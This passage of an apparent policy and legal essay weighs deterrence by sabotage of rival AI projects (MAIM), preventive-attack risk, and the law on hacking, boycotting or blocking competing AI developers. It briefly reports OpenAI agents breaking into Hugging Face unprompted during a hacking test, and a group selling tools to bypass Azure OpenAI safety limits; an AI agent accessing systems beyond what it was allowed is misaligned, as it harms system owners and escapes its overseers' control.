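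Hendrycks and Khoja think critics mistakenly judge MAIM as if it were MAD. A state does not need to survive a first strike to sabotage a rival's training run, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if the attacker is unknown. This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM lacks a guaranteed second strike, but it does not address the danger that the victim will retaliate, or that it will retaliate against the wrong country.

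Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited interventions to show a rival that others are becoming uneasy and are prepared to go further. But sabotage gives no warning if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary engineering failure, and making it obvious enough to serve as a warning increases the attacker's risk of retaliation. A private message could explain what had happened, but it would also identify the attacker.

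Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, question whether the threat of sabotage or attack would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as it would if rivals destroyed the project. If the losses are the same, the state may as well continue and hope the project survives.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. They also say that other states could then consider "sober next steps". To make continuing worse for the state than stopping, those steps would have to hurt it beyond the loss of its project. So against the most determined rivals, MAIM depends on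 the upper stages of escalation, where the risk of war is greatest.

Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of dominance better, and that sabotage would be self-defence. That claim depends on what the law counts as an armed attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments currently regard training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as completely unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence.

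A commenter who defended MAIM conceded that limited visibility and doubtful results make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. In the alternative that Wildeford and Delaney discuss, the United States would harden and conceal its projects and promise massive retaliation against any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without agreed limits. MAIM's prediction that states will spy on important AI projects and prepare to disrupt them is quite convincing. The case that this would produce a stable peace is much weaker, because it relies on inspections and shared red lines that do not yet exist.

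### How likely a preventive attack is

Political scientists distinguish a preventive attack, which a state launches because it fears becoming weaker later, from a response to an attack that is about to happen. Whether a state attacks preventively usually depends on how large a loss of power it expects, how certain it is of that loss, whether an attack would prevent it, how serious the downsides of attacking would be, and whether a milder option exists. MAIM assumes that superintelligence would make nearly all of these factors favor an attack.

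*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies a framework of the pressures for preventive attack to three AGI scenarios. It finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The second finding matters most for a dominant developer. MAIM mainly concerns a trailing state attacking the leader before it is too late, but this finding suggests that a leader is more likely to attack a follower than the reverse. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI may expect it to help with both the attack and the defence afterwards, while a state without AGI has to challenge a stronger opponent. X would be in a similar position if A had built AGI and B were about to catch up. X might then cite the danger of B's system when its real aim was to protect A's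 lead.

The expected loss of power may also be smaller than MAIM assumes. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy its weapons almost perfectly, with no chance to rehearse in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge AGI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point and add that a state that had fallen behind might steal the leader's model.

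Hendrycks and Khoja believe that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test this in advance, and leaders will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. A war could therefore start even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

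Mueller describes three ways for a state to avert attacks on its AI project. It can protect or hide the project so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer reassurance, for instance by sharing information or technology. MAIM's supporters discourage protecting or hiding projects, and threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. A state would therefore have to rely mainly on reassurance, although a developer in a close race has strong reasons to keep its methods secret.

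### The CNAS study and the Chinese reply

In the August 2026 CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers how Washington might respond if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States. The possible responses include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, and some of the strikes would come before China had AGI.

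Stokes lists these options for the government to assess. The study does not recommend an attack, and only two of its nine recommendations deal directly with intervention. CNAS advises officials to run a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Under monitoring and restricting, CNAS recommends a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and measures to keep American technology from helping Chinese developers. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

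The TechRadar headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* overstates the proposal. In the passages TechRadar quotes, Stokes writes that a state could try to sabotage the leader's system through physical infiltration or a cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls bombs and missiles "the final option", with the greatest risk of escalation. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he also says that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as below the threshold of war, but that bombing would cross a line the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

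Stokes also says that agencies would have to weigh the risk of a general war when choosing targets and weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, thinks the idea should be dropped. He said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future.

The study recommends stealing the technology more firmly than it proposes anything on bombing. Stokes argues that China's own alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify this legally and morally, though he admits that American intelligence has not for decades been organised to collect technological secrets. Theft would reduce China's lead without destroying anything, but it would also spread a technology that others think too dangerous to build. It therefore makes sense as a response to the fear of Chinese dominance, but not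 to the fear that AGI will escape control.

CNAS itself gives reasons to doubt that planners would know when to act. It divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's arrival is neither distinct nor observable. It also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for starting a war.

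Global Times, a Chinese newspaper close to the Communist Party, responded in a September 2026 commentary. It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and described the study as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had turned into fantasies of force. Because CNAS has long advised the American government and several of its people have held office, the newspaper suggested that the ideas might become official policy. It said that China would not let this happen, but did not say how. The commentary shows how readily a Chinese audience might take an American planning exercise for a threat, though it is not a statement by the Chinese government.

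The commentary treats Stokes as an advocate of strikes, but his recommendations do not support that reading. Its objection to the precedent is more persuasive. It argues that the global digital order will collapse once a government may call another country's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat. TechRadar likewise asks whether China could then bomb American data centres to protect itself. China could do so under the logic of MAIM, and it would have the stronger case as long as American developers lead.

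### Acting on a warning that may be false

Stokes wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China reached AGI before any American company. Participants similarly wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether this gave China a lasting advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they took responses that might help American developers but make a crisis more dangerous.

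Even a good test could badly mislead states if few suspected projects were close to the threshold. Suppose states suspect 1,000 AI projects over the years and 5 per cent of them are near the threshold. A test that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would flag 140 projects, including 95 that are not near the threshold. These numbers are invented, but such a test would be better than much real intelligence on secret programmes.

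| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not near it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are true, or about 32 per cent (0.045 / 0.140). A state that attacked after every alarm would hit 95 harmless projects to stop 45 dangerous ones, and would still miss five dangerous ones. If the report on B came from a test like this one, and X had no other reason to single B out, the chance that B was as close as the report claimed would also be about 32 per cent.

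The result depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are among the suspects. If half the suspected projects were near the threshold, 90 per cent of the same test's alarms would be correct. To be equally reliable when only 5 per cent were near it, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless project in 200, instead of one in ten.

A second test would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 81 per cent of the projects that failed both tests would be near the threshold. But requiring a project to fail both tests would miss nine or ten dangerous projects instead of five. Two intelligence reports are also often less independent than they look, because they may rely on the same informant or the same mistaken idea of what a dangerous project looks like.

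Repeated testing raises the chance that a harmless project will trigger a false alarm. MAIM requires states to watch one another continuously, so X would test each project many times. If X tested a harmless project once a month, with an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. If X attacked after any single alarm, it would eventually attack most of the harmless projects it watched.

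X's response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. X can reasonably answer an alarm with a 32 per cent chance of being correct by looking more closely or asking Y for an explanation, since this does little harm if B turns out to be harmless. But with about 2.1 false alarms for each true one, attacking every flagged project makes sense only if a correct attack prevents more than 2.1 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. This comparison leaves out the risk that even a correct attack starts a war.

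People who believe that B's system could kill everyone will say that it easily meets this condition. But if the harm is practically unlimited, the same reasoning would favour an attack when the alarm had a 3 per cent, or even a 0.3 per cent, chance of being true. Better intelligence would then hardly affect the decision, and Y could use the same argument against A.

If a recursion takes many months, X can wait to confirm a warning with a second source before it does anything drastic. But if it takes weeks, as Abecassis fears, X may have to either act on the first warning or not act at all.

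Y could reduce the danger by letting inspectors into B's data centre, as Hendrycks and his colleagues hope. But Y would have to trust that passing the inspection would protect B, because X could learn from the same visit where an attack would do the most damage.

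## What a company may lawfully do to a competitor's systems

If Company A acted on its own to stop Company B, it could be prosecuted, and B could sue it. The law gives A almost no freedom to access or interfere with B's systems. A has considerably more freedom to stop doing business with B, but it loses much of that freedom if it acts together with other developers.

### Breaking in

If A is an American company, its engineers would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law on hacking since 1986, if they broke into B's network to read its training logs. The CFAA forbids people to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and separately forbids them to damage a computer intentionally by sending it code or commands. It covers practically every machine connected to the internet, including machines abroad whose use affects American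 commerce or communications, so it would probably cover B's data centre in Y if B had American customers.

The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A would meet that definition by quietly corrupting some of B's training data, even if the run continued and nobody noticed for months. Intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence if it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and one wasted day of frontier training would cost far more than that. Reading the logs can bring up to five years if the engineers do it for commercial advantage, which a prosecutor could easily argue when one AI company spies on another. B could also sue for its losses and ask for an injunction.

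Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime even if the intruder takes nothing, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the intruder intends to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so, even if the impairment is temporary. Since 2015, an intruder who causes or risks serious damage to human welfare, the economy or national security can face 14 years, or life in the gravest cases. An engineer in London who corrupted a training run abroad could face trial in Britain, because the Act applies if either the engineer or the computer is there.

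Neither law makes an exception for people who break in for a good reason. The CFAA exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by American government agencies, but A is not one. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, meaning people who look for flaws to get them fixed and take care to avoid harm. An engineer who uses a flaw to stop B's work does not fit that description. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence, but it too was for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

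The dominant developer's engineers might plead necessity, a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater evil. American courts that accept it generally require an imminent harm, good reason to think the act will prevent it, and no lawful alternative. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may apply a necessity defence that Congress has not written into the statute.

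A would probably fail to show that harm was imminent, since B is reportedly still three months from building a system, let alone hurting anyone with it. A could also take its evidence to the government. The engineers would have a much better argument if B's system had already escaped and was shutting down hospitals, and they could stop it by disabling one server. Even then, they would have to act without knowing whether a jury would later agree with them.

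### Hacking back

Companies that suffer cyberattacks have long asked for permission to pursue the attackers. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computers to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor it. The bill would have required them to notify the FBI first and barred them from destroying other people's data. Graves reintroduced it in 2019, but neither version got out of committee. Critics worried that companies would blame the wrong party, because attackers often work through the computers of innocent people.

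Congress had already set a narrower rule in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies take defensive measures on their own networks, or on other networks with the owner's consent, but not measures that substantially harm anyone else's systems. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law runs until 11 December 2026, and that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035.

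A bolder proposal is to license private attackers, as governments once licensed privateers to capture enemy ships. The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant these licences, called letters of marque and reprisal. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president issue them against foreign cybercriminals, and the House referred it to committee. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but a strategy cannot change the CFAA.

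None of this would help A much. Graves wanted to protect victims of hacking, and B has not hacked anyone. Schweikert's bill targets criminal gangs, while B is a company doing something legal in its own country. To help A, Congress would have to go much further and let a company attack a competitor because of what the competitor might build.

### Asking a judge instead

A company can lawfully disrupt other people's computers with a court order, as Microsoft has done. In February 2010 it went to a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely) that sent enormous amounts of spam. Rather than hack the operators, Microsoft asked the judge to order VeriSign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, to switch off the 277 internet domains they used to send commands. The judge agreed, and the operators lost contact with much of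 their network. Microsoft has since used similar orders against many other criminal operations.

To get an order like this, a company must show that it will probably win its case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. If it wants the judge to act before the other side hears about the case, it must also set out specific facts under oath and explain why it gave no notice. In botnet cases, companies usually explain that the operators would move to new domains if warned. An order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the company must put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

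Microsoft has also used this procedure to protect an AI service. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and sold tools for bypassing its safety limits. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation.

A could bring a similar case if B had stolen A's weights. But A must first show that B has violated A's legal rights, and a competitor's research does not normally violate them just by being dangerous. If A won in an American court, the judge could order American registries and hosting companies to cut B off, but B's data centre in Y would keep running unless a court there also agreed. These limits are frustrating if A is right about B, but they also mean that A has to prove its claims to a judge who does not compete with B, and that B gets to answer them.

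The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, shows how officials respond to a break-in that no court authorized. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, apparently without instructions to do so. The lack of instructions makes criminal liability harder to establish, because the CFAA mostly punishes intentional access and it is unclear whose intention counts when software acts unprompted. Intention would be easy to establish if a company's engineers had told an agent to break into a competitor's systems. Politicians acted before the question of liability was settled. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the breach when they announced a bill on finding and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,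 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Refusing to deal with a rival

A developer has much more control over who uses its own models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, an AI coding tool maker, after SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, bought the company. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. In 2025 Anthropic cut back access for another coding tool, Windsurf, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it.

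Whether such a refusal is lawful depends first on the contract. Developers usually reserve the right to suspend customers, and many forbid them to train competing models on the outputs. If Cursor's contract let OpenAI end it with reasonable notice, Cursor could not claim a breach. If OpenAI had promised to supply Cursor for a fixed term, OpenAI might owe damages even if it had a good reason to stop.

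American competition law adds few limits for most companies. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business may generally choose its customers, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full price. The Court held the company liable because it had given up profits to hurt a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of liability.

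Cursor could say that OpenAI, like the ski company, had willingly done business with it before. But Cursor would first have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power or was close to getting it. That would be hard while Anthropic and Google sell competing models and the leading AI developer changes so often. The argument would be stronger against a developer with a lasting lead, so Company A should expect less freedom to refuse business than OpenAI has today.

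European law is stricter with dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to abuse their position. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment (1998), refusing another company access is an abuse if the access is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that company, and the refusal has no objective justification. In February 2025 the Court relaxed this test in a case about Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto. It held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use. It also accepted that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal.

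A model that a developer sells to thousands of businesses looks more like Android Auto than the private newspaper-delivery network in *Bronner*. If developer A were dominant in Europe, it would therefore probably have to justify cutting off competitor B's access. Evidence that B was using A's model to build cyber weapons might be sufficient justification, but A's fear that B was catching up would not be, even if A sincerely believed that this was dangerous.

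A dominant AI developer takes a bigger legal risk if it asks others to cut off a competitor than if it does so itself. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court held this to be an attempt to monopolise. A developer would be using much the same tactic if it bought a large share of the world's AI chips and threatened to take its orders elsewhere unless the chip maker stopped supplying a competitor. The chip maker could still decide for itself not to supply the competitor. The competitor's claim would also depend on where the harm fell, because American antitrust law covers foreign trade only when it directly and substantially affects American commerce.

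### Why rivals acting together face stricter rules

When one company refuses to deal, its liability depends mostly on whether it has a monopoly or is trying to get one. When competitors agree to refuse, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 can make the agreement illegal even if none of them is close to a monopoly. The law treats agreements more strictly because customers can usually turn to another supplier when one refuses, but not when all the suppliers have agreed to refuse.

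*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is a clear warning to an industry that wants to police itself. The guild's members designed women's dresses, which other manufacturers copied and sold cheaply. To stop this, the members refused to supply any shop that sold copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The guild inspected shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke the rules.

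The Supreme Court held the scheme illegal. It called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for an industry and punished violators, which was a job for lawmakers and courts. The guild argued that copying was a legal wrong, but the Court answered that even if it were, that would not entitle competitors to combine against copying.

Suppose that A and two other leading developers declare B's models unsafe and agree not to buy computing power from any cloud company that also serves B. They would be doing what the guild did over copied dresses. The three developers would have written the rule, judged whether B had broken it and used their combined buying power to make cloud companies punish B, and all three would stand to gain if B disappeared.

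The developers would presumably reply that an unsafe AI is much worse than a copied dress. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that reply difficult. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work, which might cause bridges and buildings to collapse.

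The Court held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", though it did not dispute that bad engineering can kill. It pointed out that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all be deadly, and that an exception for every dangerous product would amount to repealing the law. An industry that believes competition is making it unsafe has to persuade Congress to change the law rather than persuade competitors to limit competition.

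The Court's rule is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to agree to slow down, because they too argue that competition makes people careless. They can point out that a client who hires a bad engineer usually has a strong interest in whether the building stands, whereas most of the people a runaway AI might hurt would never have bought anything from its developer. Competition for customers may therefore do less to make AI safe. But the Court did not make its rule depend on how well customers can protect themselves, and this argument is probably better made to Congress than to a judge.

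Companies may still agree on safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steelmakers packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable, but it accepted that private standards can bring great benefits when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps competitors from biasing the result. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a boycott outright mainly when the group has market power or controls something its competitors need.

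### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is a mild case of joint action. Through it, Anthropic gave its partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*, members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Several of these develop their own AI models.

Reason calls the project a cartel but defends it, arguing that informal coordination between companies is more flexible and easier to reverse than regulation. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* is more skeptical. It cites an analysis on the competition-policy site ProMarket, which argued that the project could violate Section 1 and noted that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting their models. Members could repair their products early, while competitors outside the group had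 to wait.

The project looks fairly safe on the published facts. The *Colgate* rule covers a decision Anthropic makes alone about who may use its model. Neither account describes a promise by Google or Microsoft to withhold their own models from anyone, or to punish companies that buy from Anthropic's competitors. The risk would grow if members could veto a competitor's application to join, particularly if membership became the only way to protect software from a new kind of attack.

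### A standards body for frontier AI

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would go further by having competitors write common rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's report of 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has announced what it could do to a developer that ignored the standards.

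李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, might not have the resources for increasingly complex tests.

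Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body backed by the American government in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but 李 reports that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has compared their cooperation to that of airlines, which compete but help each other on safety.

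Meta and Nvidia complain that SAFA would shield the largest laboratories, and they also object to the basic idea. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, and that Huang regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve without regulation that could slow innovation. Both companies have commercial reasons to object, since Meta competes with SAFA's founders and Nvidia sells more chips when developers build quickly. Their complaint about competition still deserves an answer, because a standard that requires expensive tests costs a small company proportionally more, and the three founders would have a large say in which tests count.

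Individual responsibility, however, does not protect people outside a company if the company is careless, and a developer that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, and Bill Gates have also criticised self-regulation. Gates thinks it is not enough, which is almost the opposite of Zuckerberg's complaint.

SAFA's founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers under a federal statute, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA would have no such supervisor. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange lost an antitrust case even though it had statutory duties to police its members. It had ordered members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas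 securities firms without telling the firms why or giving them a hearing.

SAFA would probably be lawful if it published standards, let competitors and independent experts help write them, and left customers to decide whether to buy an uncertified model. It would be much more like the dress designers' guild if its founders agreed to deny computing power to uncertified developers. Google would be able to cut those developers off itself, because it rents computing power to other AI companies. If SAFA told Google to disconnect B, SAFA would also need to give B reasons and a chance to respond, which the stock exchange failed to do in its case.

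The launch may still be some way off. The founders had disagreements, and SAFA had no leader in September. The working group was still discussing candidates and, according to The Information's sources, had not formally approached some of them.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

Developers that want to cooperate have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the American competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began consulting on new ones in early 2026, but had not issued them when AI Central reviewed the matter. A company can instead ask the Justice Department whether it would object to the company's plan, though an answer can take months.

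The president can also sponsor an agreement between competitors under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that nothing less restrictive would work. The Trump administration has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy. One would give developers fairly strong protection, but only if the government chose to initiate it.

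The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks on 23 July 2026, would give AI companies their own exemption. Companies could exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

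Companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce such risks, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the risks overall. The notices would stay secret, so a competitor might not learn of an agreement until it was affected.

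The exemption for agreements might cover more than its sponsors intend, because it applies to limits on "artificial intelligence", not only on the companies' own AI. The bill's list of risks includes certain foreign adversaries, or companies they control, developing AI in a way that seriously threatens American national security. If Y were on the list of adversaries and controlled B, A and several cloud companies might agree to deny B computing power, notify the Justice Department and claim the exemption.

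The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal. But the bill's clause on boycotts applies only to exchanges of information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. A court might fill this gap by reading the bill's antitrust exemption narrowly. A dominant developer would also struggle to prove that its purpose was exclusively security if it stood to gain from a competitor's absence. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the clause to such agreements. The exemption would cover only antitrust law, so the developer could not use it to excuse hacking.

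Representative Bob Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and let the FTC challenge an agreement in court. The July bill leaves both roles to the Justice Department. The change removes a likely opponent, since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he accused AI companies of "moat digging", or seeking barriers to keep out challengers.

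Other officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, invited any laboratory with a concern to see him. Lehane has said that OpenAI needs no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google. Supporters of the bill answer that uncertainty alone can keep companies silent. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

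Both sides have a point because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Existing law probably allows companies to warn each other about a stolen model or a new method of attack, as the agencies allowed for other cyber threats in a 2014 policy statement. But as Mondaq notes, that statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The engineers' case causes the most trouble for an agreement to slow down, which some companies want. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

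The exemption's future now depends on the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg's source also said the bill included the Schiff–Banks proposal. But a vote to start debate on the Senate's version failed in July, debate had still not begun by early November, and the two chambers had yet to agree on a final text.

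### A public power to block models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power that companies lack. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the last principle would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

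The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models and has delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei argues that voluntary steps like these are not enough, because one company that backs out can endanger everybody.

He had already compared AI with aircraft in June, when he argued that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill with a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that could do over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to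 come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give the commerce secretary more discretion. According to WLRN, the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would be faster than going to court, but it would protect a developer less if the secretary was wrong or wanted to punish it for something else.

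Amodei's critics say these rules would protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that big laboratories can afford "armies of lawyers" and would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that it would delay models and handicap the United States against China.

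Critics can point to the timing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, so it has ample money for compliance and many shareholders who would benefit from weaker competition. Amodei also wants the government to block chip exports to China and take tougher measures against distillation, which would directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

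The charge is weaker against the blocking power itself. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover developers of very large models only if they have over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so most start-ups would be unaffected. A challenger rich enough to threaten the leaders would come under the rules, but the leaders would be covered too, and the 60-to-90-day wait would be far longer than the one Anthropic now observes. A company that was ahead when the law took effect might still benefit, because rules that slow every large developer make it harder for others to overtake the leader.

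Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that feared a competitor's model could report it to the Commerce Department but could not decide the case. The department would need evidence that would satisfy a judge, and the developer's own models would face the same test. An official might still favour the laboratory with the best connections, as Le Pogam fears, though a judge would make that harder.

This would help A only with competitors that an American court can reach. A judge might stop B from offering its model to American customers but could not realistically stop the training run in Y. If Y refused to act, A would have to turn to its own government, which would be bound by the rules on what one state may do inside another.

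## Monitoring, restriction and sabotage under the rules on intervention and sovereignty

If A's engineers corrupt B's training run, Y can complain to X only if the sabotage counts as X's own act, or if X knew about it and failed to stop it.

### When a company's act counts as its state's

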